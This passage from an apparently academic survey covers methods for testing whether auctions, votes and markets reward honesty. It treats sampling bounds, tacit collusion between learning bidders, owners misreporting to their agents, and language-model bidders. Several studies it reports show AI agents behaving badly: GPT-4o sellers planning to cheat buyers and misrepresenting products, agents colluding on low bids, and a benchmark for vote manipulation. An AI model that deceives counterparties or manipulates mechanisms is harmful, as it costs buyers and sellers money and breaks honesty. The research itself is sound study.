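Tests on a smaller auction, with two goods and three bidders, suggest that such errors were small there. Repeated runs with different random numbers changed the result by less than a millionth on average. The bids also stayed within 0.004 of known equilibria in 16 variants of the auction. In one variant, the bids initially differed from the published formula, and its authors confirmed that it was wrong. These checks are less informative about the auction with eight goods, where nobody knows the exact equilibrium.

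### Bounding the gap from samples

Balcan and colleagues assume less knowledge and account for sampling error. The tester has only a sample of values and does not know their distribution. For every pair of a true value and a report on a grid, the program calculates the average gain from misreporting when the sampled rivals bid honestly. The largest average gain is the estimate, which can be too low if the sample is unrepresentative or the best misreport lies between grid points.

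The grid error depends on how widely the jumps in the bidder's payoff are spread. Let w be the greatest distance from any bid to the nearest grid point, and let k be the largest number of sampled rival bids within w of any single point. In a first-price auction, moving a bid by w changes the price by at most w and changes the winner in at most k of the N sampled auctions. Balcan and colleagues scale payoffs to lie between −1 and 1, so a change of winner matters by at most 2. The average payoff therefore changes by at most

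w + 2k/N

The program rounds both the true value and the report, and each rounding can affect the deviator's payoff and the honest payoff, so the total grid error is at most four times this. Adding the sampling error gives, for a first-price auction with n bidders,

gap ≤ estimate + 4w + 8k/N + 2√((2d/N) ln(eN/d)) + 2√(ln(2n/δ)/(2N))

Here d, the *pseudo-dimension*, measures how varied the possible payoff functions are and equals 2 for this auction. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

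Suppose there are two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1, the sample contains 10,000 rival bids, and grid points are 0.01 apart, so w is 0.005. An interval of width 0.01 contains about 100 sampled bids on average, and suppose none contains more than 150. With δ = 0.01, the four error terms are

0.02 + 0.12 + 0.123 + 0.035 ≈ 0.30

The true gap is 0.25, for a bidder with value 1 who bids 0.5 instead of 1. Even if the estimate were exact, the certified limit would be 0.55. With a million samples, a grid ten times finer and at most 1,200 sampled bids in any interval of width 0.001, the error falls to about 0.03 and the limit to 0.28. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as much data.

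For a first-price bidder with a given value, a simpler argument gives a tighter limit on the error from a grid with spacing 0.01. Raising the best bid to the next grid point loses no auctions and adds at most 0.01 to the price. If the higher bid would exceed the value, the gain was below 0.01 anyway. The grid therefore understates the average gain in the sample by at most 0.01. Balcan and colleagues need a more cautious argument because theirs must also cover auctions in which a higher bid has less predictable effects.

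Their guarantee requires independent values that do not cluster too tightly, since clustered values would put many jumps close together. It covers several auction formats, including sales of many identical units and the generalized second-price auction used for search advertising. In principle it applies to auctions of any size, but the error can grow very quickly. For first-price combinatorial auctions with ℓ items, it grows in proportion to

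(n + 1)^(2ℓ) × √ℓ / √N

With six bidders and eight items, as in the largest auction that Bosshard and colleagues solved, this formula falls below 1 only after about 10²⁸ samples, ignoring constants. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the formula lets bidders value every possible bundle, while Bosshard and colleagues let each bidder value only two.

### Strategic rivals and related values

Pieroth and Sandholm extend the sampling method to rivals who do not bid honestly. The tester needs a sample of values with either the matching bids or the strategies that produced them. Under these strategies, the bid must change with the value neither too fast nor too slowly. If a rival bids half their value, the same number of bids falls in half the range, so the jumps in the payoff are twice as dense. If the rival makes one fixed bid for a range of values, perhaps because of a budget limit, the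 jumps all fall at one point and the guarantee no longer applies.

In combinatorial auctions, this squeezing affects every bundle. With three items and rivals who bid half their values, the formula requires a grid 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times finer than it does when rivals bid honestly. Even a coarse grid with 10 bids for each of the seven bundles contains 10 million reports.

Pieroth and Sandholm also handle auctions in which one bidder's information is correlated with the others'. Companies bidding for an oil field, for example, may each estimate how much oil it holds, and a company with a high estimate should expect high bids from its rivals. To calculate that company's best bid, a tester would want many samples of the rivals' bids from cases where the company had exactly that estimate. But if estimates can take any value, the same one will almost never appear twice.

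The method divides a bidder's possible observations into bins. For each bin, the program pools the samples and tries every bid on a grid to find the one that would have earned the most on average. It then averages these best earnings across bins, weighted by how often each bin occurs, and subtracts what the bidder's actual strategy earned on average. It adds a margin to this estimated gain to cover sampling error, gaps in the grid, and treating all observations in a bin alike.

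The last part of the margin depends on the *total variation distance* τ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose a rival's bid is uniform over an interval of length 1 starting at the bidder's own observation. Two observations 0.1 apart then give bid distributions that are 0.1 apart in total variation, so bins of width 0.1 have τ = 0.1.

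Narrower bins reduce τ but leave fewer samples in each. Suppose 100,000 samples fall evenly into 10 bins, with τ = 0.1 and a sampling error of 0.05, for a total error of 0.15. With 100 bins, τ falls to 0.01, but each bin has a tenth of the samples, so sampling error roughly triples to 0.16 and the total rises to 0.17. Pieroth and Sandholm acknowledge that τ is difficult to calculate for most distributions.

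Balcan and colleagues had also published an earlier guarantee for related values. According to Pieroth and Sandholm, Balcan's group retracted it after the two pointed out that it was wrong because it ignored that a bidder's strategy can depend on the bidder's type.

### Worst cases, averages and several rounds

The figures from these methods measure different things. In the same first-price example, if the bidder's own value is also uniform between 0 and 1, the gain over honest bidding is at most 0.25 and averages 0.083. The average rises to 0.167 if the bidder sees the rival's bid first. The last column of the table shows the true gap that each method is meant to measure in this auction.

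| Method | Bidder's own value | Type of result | Gap in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoma and colleagues | Average | Lower bound, apart from sampling error | 0.083 |
| Guresti and colleagues | Average, with rivals' types known | Estimate in larger games | 0.167 |
| Bosshard and colleagues | Worst case | Upper bound if profits at grid points are exact | 0.25 |
| Balcan and colleagues | Worst case | Upper bound with high probability | 0.25 |
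| Pieroth and Sandholm, independent values | Worst case | Upper bound with high probability | 0.25 |
| Pieroth and Sandholm, related values | Average | Upper bound with high probability | 0.083 |

All six average over the rivals' values, so even the worst-case results do not show that truthful bidding is nearly optimal against every set of rival bids.

The three sets of proofs are for auctions in which everyone bids once. In an auction with two rounds, a bidder needs a plan that specifies a second bid for every price it might see in the first round. The straight-line argument should still work in principle, because a bidder following any fixed plan also wins with some probability and pays some average amount. But the argument requires the profit of the best plan at each grid point, and a learning agent can supply only the profit of the best plan it has found, which could make the upper bound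 too low.

Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken extended the search-and-verify approach to sequential auctions in 2023. They note that they had to simplify the game by making assumptions about the auction's structure and the bidders' shared knowledge. Deep reinforcement learning avoids those assumptions but does not provide an upper bound.

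## Repeated auctions in which every bidder is a learning algorithm

Thoma and colleagues' agent could approach a best response because its rivals kept to fixed strategies. If the rivals are learning too, the best response keeps changing. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction each value the item at 1, and one of them always bids 0.30. The other's best response is to bid slightly more, say 0.35. The first bidder then loses every auction, tries other bids and may settle on 0.40, and then 0.35 earns nothing. Two agents that learn this way can end up bidding far below the competitive level, although nobody programmed them to cooperate and either could raise its immediate profit by bidding more.

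Advertisers commonly leave their bidding to learning algorithms, which may not learn to bid honestly in a truthful auction. Even if an honest bid is optimal, an advertiser may gain by misreporting its value to its own algorithm.

### Two Q-learners and two auction formats

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two bidders who both value the item at 1 and choose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. Each agent is a simple Q-learner that keeps one estimate per bid and, after each auction, updates only the estimate for the bid it made, with a learning rate of 0.05 and a weight of 0.99 on future rewards. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate but sometimes bids at random. Its only feedback is its own profit, and it keeps no record of past auctions, so it cannot follow a rule such as "bid high if the rival bid high last time".

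Each auction format ran 1,000 times, with a million auctions in each run. In the second-price auction, both agents settled on bids of 0.95, the equilibrium for a single auction. In the first-price auction, theory predicts bids of 0.90 or 0.95, but the seller's average revenue was only 0.24.

The theory of repeated games doesn't explain the difference. Patient bidders can sustain low bids by threatening to bid high forever if anyone deviates. With these 19 bids, the threat can keep both bidders at 0.05 in the first-price format if they value the next auction's profit at least 0.486 times as much as the current one's. The threshold in the second-price format is almost the same, at 0.514, and agents without memory can't make such threats anyway.

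### How the bids stay low

Suppose both agents bid 0.30 in the first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One of them eventually discovers by accident that a higher bid earns more. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's example, it jumps to 0.60, wins every time and earns 0.40. A bid of 0.35 would also win every time but earn 0.65, so the agent learns to outbid its rival by a single step. In a second-price auction, every bid from 0.35 to 0.95 would earn the same 0.70 against a rival at 0.30, so the agent would have no incentive to lower its bid after the jump.

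Meanwhile, the losing agent's estimate for 0.30 falls, and it starts trying other bids. Suppose the two agents next meet at 0.35. Each now earns 0.325, less than it earned when both bid 0.30. Neither agent has information showing that 0.30 paid well only because its rival was bidding 0.30 too, so they tend to drift back to 0.30. With a constant exploration rate of 0.1%, the agents were still moving between low bids after 100 million auctions.

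Neither agent is playing a best response. When both bid 0.30, either could gain 0.30 per auction by bidding 0.35 if the other kept bidding 0.30, so NashConv is 0.60. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of either one would easily find this deviation.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several other explanations. One was that agents learn more easily when a single bid is best whatever the rival does. No such bid exists in auctions where the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids, yet the agents still bid competitively in them when the price was close to the second-highest bid. Another was that random exploration rarely finds a profitable deviation in a first-price auction, but restricting exploration to neighbouring bids hardly changed the results. The researchers also started both agents at 0.40. With enough exploration, the second-price bidders climbed back to the competitive level,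 while the first-price bidders stayed low. Bids fell in the second-price auction too when the researchers added an artificial pull towards low bids, which supports their explanation.

When Google moved its display advertising auctions to the first-price format in 2019, it began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. An agent with this information can calculate what every bid would have earned and update all 19 estimates. If both agents bid 0.35, the information shows that 0.30 would have lost, so the estimate for 0.30 falls and the agents have no reason to return to it. In the simulations, updating every estimate brought first-price bids close to the competitive level. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that agents with a memory of past bids might instead use the information to collude.

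### How far the result generalises

Rawat (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Auctions*, ran three experiments of 500 trials each, with up to 100,000 auctions per trial. The number of bidders, the reserve price and the details of the learning algorithm varied at random across trials. In the second and third experiments, bidders received new information about the item in every auction, and the item's value to each bidder could depend partly on rivals' information.

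| Values | Learning method | Effect of the first-price format on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | Q-learning | −0.09 |
| Changing | Q-learning | −0.12 |
| Changing | LinUCB, a bandit method | −0.21 |

The first-price auction earned less in all three experiments, but the loss was much smaller than the 0.71 that Banchio and Skrzypacz found. Their setting, with two bidders and no reserve price, seems unusually favourable to low bids. Rawat's trials had two, four or six bidders and often a reserve price.

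Updating the estimates for all bids reduced the loss in the first experiment from 0.116 to 0.068. Letting agents see earlier bids made no significant difference to the loss, which is some evidence against the worry about memory. Adding bidders reduced the loss with Q-learning but increased it with LinUCB. The effect of the exploration method is unclear, because Rawat reports in the abstract that Boltzmann exploration, which favours bids with higher estimates, makes collusion more likely, but reports in the results that it reduces the loss.

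In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023) reproduced the original result but concluded that collusion was the exception. Collusion was sensitive to the Q-learners' settings and did not appear when Q-learners faced agents using Exp3 or Thompson sampling, two other bandit methods. Since Rawat found large losses with LinUCB, the risk probably depends on which algorithm bidders use, not just on whether they learn.

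Advertising agencies often maximise return on investment instead of profit. Bichler and colleagues also show that when a few such bidders compete, a first-price auction earns less than a second-price auction even in equilibrium, so a fall in revenue after a change of format does not prove collusion.

Theorists have tried to identify learning algorithms that cannot collude. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) studies two sellers who repeatedly set prices. In earlier simulations of this market, Q-learners captured about 70% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn. Nisan and Zerah prove that some no-regret learners can also collude, but "domination-avoiding" agents cannot. Such an agent almost never takes an action if some other action has done better in nearly every past round.

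Nisan and Zerah explain that Q-learners can break this rule because they also consider future profits. If they remember the last prices, they can learn that a price cut starts a price war. Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents have no memory, so their low bids must instead come from out-of-date estimates. The guarantee is also of little use for first-price auctions. On the grid of 19 bids, only 0.95 earns anything against a rival who bids 0.95, but it earns less than lower winning bids against rivals who bid less. So no bid earns more than another against every rival, and the guarantee rules none out.

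### A losing agent that stops learning

The second-price auction worked well for two Q-learners with equal values. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found a problem when values are unequal and stay the same from auction to auction. Most of their agents use multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm. The agent chooses each bid with a probability proportional to its weight, and after each auction it updates every weight:

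w(b) ← w(b) × (1 + η × the profit that b would have earned)

Suppose one agent has a value of 1 and the other 0.5, and neither may bid above its value. Both start with random bids. The higher-value agent soon learns that any bid above 0.5 wins, and it rarely bids less. From then on, the lower-value agent earns nothing whatever it bids, so its weights stop changing.

The weaker agent learns very little from the early auctions. Suppose the stronger agent bids 0.2 in 100 of them. Each time, a bid of 0.3 would have earned the weaker agent 0.3, and a bid of 0.1 would have earned nothing. With η = 0.01, the weight on 0.3 grows to 1.003¹⁰⁰, or about 1.35, times the weight on 0.1, and then stays at that ratio. The weaker agent keeps bidding throughout the range from 0 to 0.5, with only a mild preference for high bids. In the simulation, the stronger agent paid about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5.

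The auction is still truthful, since no bid would earn the weaker agent more than its honest bid of 0.5. But once the stronger agent always bids above 0.5, the weaker agent does equally well by bidding less than 0.5, so it has no reason to bid honestly. Its underbidding reduces the seller's revenue by almost half.

The problem can disappear when bidders' values change between auctions. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) shows that *mean-based* learners, which rarely make bids whose average past payoff is clearly inferior, converge to honest bidding in second-price auctions if values are drawn anew for every auction and the learners start with a phase of pure exploration. A bidder with a low value in one auction may have the highest value in the next, so it continues to receive useful feedback.

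### Owners who mislead their own agents

Suppose the first owner values the item at 0.4 and the second at 0.5. If both report their true values to their agents, the first agent always loses and its owner earns nothing. But if the first owner reports a value of 1, the agents behave as in the previous example. The first agent always wins, even though its owner values the item less, and it pays about 0.27, so its owner earns about 0.13 per auction.

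The lie is profitable only because it changes what the other agent learns. When both owners are honest, the second agent's bids settle between 0.4 and 0.5 and average 0.45, so beating them would cost the first owner 0.05 per auction. After the lie, the second agent now always loses, so it never learns to bid its full value.

Kolumbus and Nisan call the owners' choice of what to tell their agents a *meta-game*. Their companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), calls this game *manipulation-free* if it is a Nash equilibrium for all owners to report honestly. The second-price example is not manipulation-free. In the equilibria that Kolumbus and Nisan identify, one owner exaggerates as much as possible and the other can report almost anything that loses, so the seller's revenue is hard to predict.

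The first-price auction reverses the result. If mean-based agents settle into a stable pattern, the agent with the higher reported value almost always wins and pays about the lower reported value. The owner with value 0.4 who claims a value of 1 would therefore win at about 0.5 and lose about 0.1 per auction. An owner with value 1 facing a rival at 0.5 cannot lower the price by claiming 0.6, and would lose the item by claiming 0.4. Owners should therefore report their true values to their agents, even though the agents bid below those values.

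This result needs more than the no-regret property. Suppose two agents with value 1 always bid the same amount, which is equally likely to be 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73. Each earns about 0.271 per auction. An agent that switched to a fixed bid would earn at most about 0.27, for example by always bidding just above 0.46 and winning half the auctions. Neither agent has any regret, yet the seller receives only 0.46 on average instead of about 1. Mean-based learners would soon abandon this pattern because they would stop bidding 0, which earns only 0.125 as a fixed bid.

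An owner can also gain by misreporting in a more complicated first-price auction. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated the sale of two advertising slots to two owners who each value a click at 1. The second slot attracts half as many clicks as the first. In equilibrium, one owner exaggerates as much as possible and the other reports about 0.54. The seller then gets 11% of the total value, compared with 31% when both owners are honest. Each owner would prefer to be the one who exaggerates, but if both do, both lose money.

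### Adding randomness to keep the loser learning

*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) extends the second-price result to a broad class of deterministic truthful auctions. When two multiplicative-weights agents have fixed values and the winner's learning rate is at least as high as the loser's, the loser's average bid stays below its value.

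A loser that learns much faster can escape this in many auctions, including the second-price auction. If the winner's learning rate is 0.001 and the loser's is 0.01, the winner needs on the order of 1,000 auctions to stop making low bids, while the loser needs only about 100 to learn from them. But sellers usually can't choose bidders' learning rates.

Aggarwal and colleagues instead change the auction so that a losing agent still has a reason to bid honestly. They call an auction *strictly* truthful if every dishonest bid earns less than the honest one, whatever the rivals bid. A simple example is a lottery that picks a bidder at random, draws a price p uniformly between 0 and 1, and sells to that bidder if their bid is at least p. Once picked, a bidder with value v who bids b earns on average

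vb − b²/2 = v²/2 − (v − b)²/2

A bidder's expected payoff from the lottery is largest only when the bid b equals the value v. A bidder with value 0.5 who bids 0.3 earns on average 0.02 less than by bidding honestly each time the lottery picks them. Using the lottery occasionally and a second-price auction the rest of the time makes the combined auction strictly truthful. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that mean-based agents then converge to honest bids and that an owner's long-run gain from lying to the agent shrinks towards zero. With enough auctions, the seller's revenue can come arbitrarily close to that of Myerson's optimal auction with honest bidders. A second-price auction with a reserve price cannot do this with such agents, although it is optimal when bidders are rational and their values come from the same regular distribution.

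The lottery costs revenue because it sometimes sells to the wrong bidder or at a low price. Suppose the seller uses it in a share λ of T auctions, and the agents' learning rate is about 1/√T. The lottery then costs roughly λT, and the agents need about √T/λ auctions to learn honest bids. The total loss is smallest, at about T^(3/4), when λ is about T^(−1/4). A seller who can change the rules once can reduce the loss to about √T by running a strictly truthful auction for about √T rounds and then switching to second-price. With a million auctions, and ignoring constants, this reduces the loss from about 32,000 to about 1,000.

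The seller must fix the date of the switch in advance, because if it depended on bids, bidders could gain by influencing it. The analysis also assumes that bidders never bid above their values and that they learn after each auction what each possible bid would have earned.

### When an owner should be honest

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, gives a general condition for honesty towards a *proxy*, any program that turns an owner's report into a bid. The owner can obtain only the bids that some report would produce. With the rivals' strategies fixed, the most the owner can gain by lying is

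(profit from the best obtainable bid) − (profit from the bid that an honest report produces)

Dube calls this difference *within-range regret*. The equation follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows why the auction format alone doesn't determine whether owners should be honest. If a proxy bids whatever value its owner reports, honesty is best in a second-price auction. In the earlier first-price example, with a value of 0.8 and a rival who bids uniformly between 0 and 1, an honest report to the same proxy earns nothing, while a report of 0.4 earns 0.16 on average. If the proxy instead bids half the reported value, honesty is best in that first-price auction, and the owner should report double the true value in the second-price auction.

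| Auction | Bidding agent | Truthful rule? | Agent bids the reported value? | Owner should be honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Bids the report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First-price | Bids the report | No | Yes | No |
| Second-price, fixed values | Multiplicative weights | Yes | Not if it always loses | No |
| First-price, fixed values | Mean-based, if bids converge | No | Not if it wins | Yes |
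| Strictly truthful, fixed values | Mean-based | Yes | Yes, eventually | Yes, nearly |

Dube presents Kolumbus and Nisan's reversal between first- and second-price auctions as a case of the same equation, which works only if the "mechanism" includes the whole learning process. If the rival's bids stayed fixed, the owner with value 0.4 would lose 0.05 by claiming a value of 1. The owner gains 0.13 because the rival later changes behaviour.

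The equation also applies to limits on what a proxy may bid. Suppose the best bid is half the owner's value, but a safety rule caps the proxy's bid at 40% of the reported value. An owner with a value of 200 can restore the best bid of 100 by reporting 250. Dube proves that honesty is not optimal if a limit moves the honest report's bid away from the best one but some other report still produces the best bid.

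In July 2026 Dube tested this with 25 language models that bid for a client in a simulated first-price auction. The program reduced the part of every bid above 40 by 60%, without telling the models. When the client's value was 200, most models bid 100, which the program cut to 64, so the client could gain by reporting a value of about 380. With every model, the client could gain by exaggerating. This result was largely built into the design, because 17 of the models bid half the reported value, up to the maximum useful bid, and therefore had identical results. Five of the models also chose from a menu of permitted bids that included the best one. Four of them picked it when the client was honest, so the client had no reason to lie.

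## Language-model agents in auctions, votes and markets

Most of the language models in Dube's test bid half their client's value, a sensible bid in a first-price auction, although nobody had trained them on that auction. A language model reads the rules in words and may already have learned auction theory, so it can find a profitable deviation in its first auction, while a Q-learner would need thousands. It can also misread the rules or apply a strategy that suits a different auction, and so bid dishonestly when honesty would earn more.

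A tester has to distinguish dishonest reports that exploit a mechanism from those that are mistakes. If a mechanism has an incentive-compatibility gap, a dishonest report may exploit it. A second-price auction has no such gap, so a dishonest bid there is a mistake and casts no doubt on the proof that the auction is truthful. These mistakes still matter to a seller because they can change who wins and at what price. They also make incentives less reliable. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a paper on online marketplaces, points out that a rule tuned for a perfectly rational seller may have no effect on a language model, whose behaviour depends on its prompt.

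### Errors in truthful auctions

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and smaller numbers with four other models: Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025), GPT-5-mini (August 2025) and Llama-3-8B. Each auction had three bidders, all run by the same model and prompted to maximise expected profit. Four of the seven formats, two second-price auctions and two single-item clock auctions, are truthful when bidders know their own values. The other three were a first-price auction and two auctions of an item whose value was unknown but the same for every bidder.

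The researchers measured

deviation = 100 × (average distance between the bid and the theoretical bid) / (average theoretical bid)

In the truthful formats, the theoretical bid is the bidder's value. The figures for people are reconstructed from published laboratory results. A dash means the model produced fewer than 30 usable bids.

| Truthful format | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3-8B |
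|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Clock, exits visible | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |
| Clock, exits hidden | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |

GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly its value in both second-price auctions. It produced no usable bids in the clock auctions because it stated the optimal strategy at the start and never went through the rounds. The other models often erred in the opposite direction from people. With independent values, about 92% of people's untruthful bids were too high, while 81% of GPT-4o's clear errors were too low. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only model that mostly overbid. Shah and colleagues found no meaningful learning when they repeated the sealed-bid auctions and showed bidders the earlier results.

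Albayaydh and Zhao reported an even sharper difference between two models under the same truthful rules in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (August 2026). They ran 30 second-price auctions with Llama 4 Scout (released in 2025) and 30 with Llama 3.1 8B (2024). Llama 4 Scout's winning bid equalled its value of 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B's did so in only one, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

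These errors, which occurred in 29 of Llama 3.1 8B's 30 trials, reduced neither profit nor efficiency, because the bidder with the highest value still won every auction and a winner's own bid does not affect the price. A platform that monitored only who won would have seen no difference between the models. However, Albayaydh and Zhao scored only winning bids, and the winner's value seems to have been 90 every time, so the 30 trials are closer to one test case repeated 30 times. In a first run, Llama 4 Scout looked less honest than it was because the program read the first number in each reply as the bid, when the actual bid came last.

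### Strategies borrowed from other auctions

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) looked for the source of such errors by having models write a short plan before each bid. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B in auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. The most common plan in the second-price auction was suited to a first-price auction. With a value of $34, for example, GPT-4o bid $33.90 and wrote, "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win."

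GPT-4o barely adjusted its bids to the payment rule. On average, it bid 82% of its value when the winner paid the highest bid and 88% when the winner paid the second- or third-highest. With three bidders and uniform values, the equilibrium bids under these rules are 67%, 100% and 200% of value, respectively.

The cost of bidding too low in a second-price auction is easy to work out. Suppose two honest rivals have values uniform between 0 and 1, and a bidder with value v bids av, where a is at most 1. The highest rival bid m has density 2m, so the expected profit is the integral of (v − m) × 2m from 0 to av, which is v³(a² − 2a³/3). Dividing by the honest profit, v³/3, gives

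share of the honest profit = 3a² − 2a³

For a = 0.88 this is 96%, so bidding 12% too low costs only about 4% of the profit.

Changing the presentation reduced the errors. In a clock auction with hidden exits, Gemma bid an average of $0.30 below value, down from $5.30 below. In the sealed-bid auction, Zhu and colleagues added a short explanation, including the sentence "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay." Across the four models, the average distance between bid and value fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Setting out the outcomes of winning and losing reduced it to $1.29. Asking models to predict what their rivals would do raised it from $3.16 to $3.93, even though the best strategy doesn't depend on rivals' bids. Both sealed-bid improvements are statistically significant as planned comparisons, but narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold after a correction for all 20 prompts tested.

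Bidding improved after the explanation was added, but none of the 600 plans written afterwards contained the explanation's point that a bid affects only whether the bidder wins. A tester should therefore judge a model by its bids rather than its written plans.

Under the standard wording, the newer models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had an average error of only $0.03. But rewording the same rule could bring large errors back. One version told each bidder that the highest rival bid was their "price to win", and that they would pay this price if they bid more. Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. Knowing auction theory made Claude Sonnet 5's error larger and more systematic. In 145 plans, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, which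 is to bid two-thirds of the value, but applied it to the second-price auction. By the formula above, this bid gives up 26% of the profit against honest rivals.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had also varied the wording of bidders' prompts in an earlier study, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. One prompt stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other stressed that higher bids win more often. Results from a single prompt therefore can't show how a model will bid in general.

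Language models make similar errors in mechanisms that assign students to schools. In *deferred acceptance*, students apply to schools in order of preference, and each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicant and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. Honest ranking is a dominant strategy for students. With four students and four schools, the four older models in the study by Zhu and colleagues put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. Explaining to the models that rejection never removes a student from consideration elsewhere cut this to 0.2%, while asking them to think one rejection ahead raised it to 7.8%.

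Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that language models reported their true preferences much more often than people did, under deferred acceptance and under a more efficient variant that is not strategy-proof. Top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, did not always produce more honesty than that variant. Under the variant, an honest model may have missed a profitable misreport, so a high rate of honesty does not show that a mechanism rewards it.

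### An exact test for strategic voters

Elections offer profitable misreports, so a test can measure whether a model finds them. The benchmark in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (June 2026) gives a model its preferences, the voting rule, the tie-breaking order and the ballots of four other voters. Each election has three to five candidates and uses one of five rules: Plurality, Borda, approval voting, Instant Runoff or Copeland, which elects the candidate with the best record in head-to-head contests. A program called the *oracle* then tries every ballot the model could have cast, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approved candidates, and records who would win with each.

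In the earlier Plurality example, a voter who ranks C over B over A can make B win instead of A by putting B first. An oracle would mark both rankings that start with B as profitable, and as optimal because no ballot can elect C.

The benchmark has 300 elections in which the voter can gain by misreporting and 300 in which it can't. Its three main scores are:

- **Discovery rate:** how often the model's ballot elects a candidate it prefers to the honest winner, when this is possible
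- **Optimal manipulation rate:** how often its ballot elects the best candidate it could get, in the same elections
- **False manipulation rate:** how often it casts a dishonest ballot when no ballot could improve the result

| Voter | Discovery | Optimal | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random valid ballot | 22.0% | 20.8% | 92.8% |
| Oracle | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues published these baselines but no scores for language models, and no later results appear to have been published as of early December 2026. The planned experiment would test four models on each election, using four prompts. One asks for a sincere vote, one asks for the best obtainable winner, one stresses the civic value of honesty, and one tells the model it is an expert on voting. The comparison could show whether a model that votes honestly is unwilling or unable to manipulate.

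The discovery rate needs a separate baseline for each voting rule, because a random ballot succeeds in 30% of the manipulable Instant Runoff elections but 13% of the Borda ones. A model that scored 30% on both would beat chance only under Borda. By contrast, Borda was easier to exploit than Instant Runoff for the networks trained to manipulate votes on limited information.

The false manipulation rate includes harmless differences as well as mistakes. Plurality counts only first places, but voters in the benchmark must still submit a full ranking, so swapping the last two candidates counts as a "false manipulation" even though it cannot affect the result. Counting the ballots that elected a worse candidate would separate harmful errors from harmless ones.

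### Sellers who say they will cheat

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) studied a simulated market in which cheating was profitable. GPT-4o played all the sellers and buyers. A seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality product and $1 on an honest low-quality one, but $6 by selling a low-quality product as high-quality. The deceived buyer lost $4. Buyers could see a seller's ratings before buying, but learned a product's true quality only afterwards.

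Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans and checked the answers for five ways of exploiting the rating system. All the sellers planned to exploit the end of the game, when bad ratings could no longer hurt them. 63% planned to shed a bad reputation by re-entering the market under a new identity, and 43% planned to exploit the early rounds, before any ratings appeared. Fewer planned to build up a reputation on cheap goods and cheat on expensive ones (23%) or to exploit the delay before new ratings became visible (16%).

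These percentages measure stated intentions, and asking about the future may have prompted some of the plans. Actual cheating was much less common, with misrepresented products making up an average of 46 of 357 sales per run, or 13%. Both sets of figures are rough because they come from only five runs per condition and one model from 2024.

Lei and colleagues then let sellers attach a *warrant*, a deposit that the seller loses if a buyer proves the advertisement false. For products advertised as high-quality, the deposit was $8, so a seller caught cheating lost $2 overall. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, cheating earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, less than the $4 from selling honestly once p is above a quarter. Misrepresented products fell to 14 of 462 sales, or 3%. But warrants were optional, so a seller could still cheat without one, and the protection depended on buyers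 preferring products that had them. When the researchers sent sellers messages about a price war, misrepresented products were about as common with warrants (8.0 per run) as without (9.8).

### Testing a cartel by forcing someone to cheat

High prices are also ambiguous evidence of strategy. Sellers may keep prices up because each fears that the others would retaliate against a price cut, or because none of them has noticed that a cut would pay. The low bids of the Q-learners in first-price auctions had the second kind of cause. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (October 2026), Tran and Yu devised an experiment to distinguish the two explanations. They point out that earlier work, including Fish and colleagues', had looked for retaliation partly in correlations between one firm's price and its rival's previous price. Firms that only maximise their current profit also follow each other's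 prices, so such a correlation is weak evidence of retaliation.

Most of their tests used a pricing game between two firms, in which customers shift gradually towards the cheaper one. Each unit costs 1 to make, the equilibrium price for a single round is 1.47, and the price that maximises joint profit is about 1.92. A price index puts these two prices at 0 and 1. The test, which they call an *audit*, works as follows:

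1. Save a running game and make a copy of it, including each agent's history and notes and all random draws still to come.
2. In the copy, force one firm to deviate for one round, for example by cutting its price by 10%.
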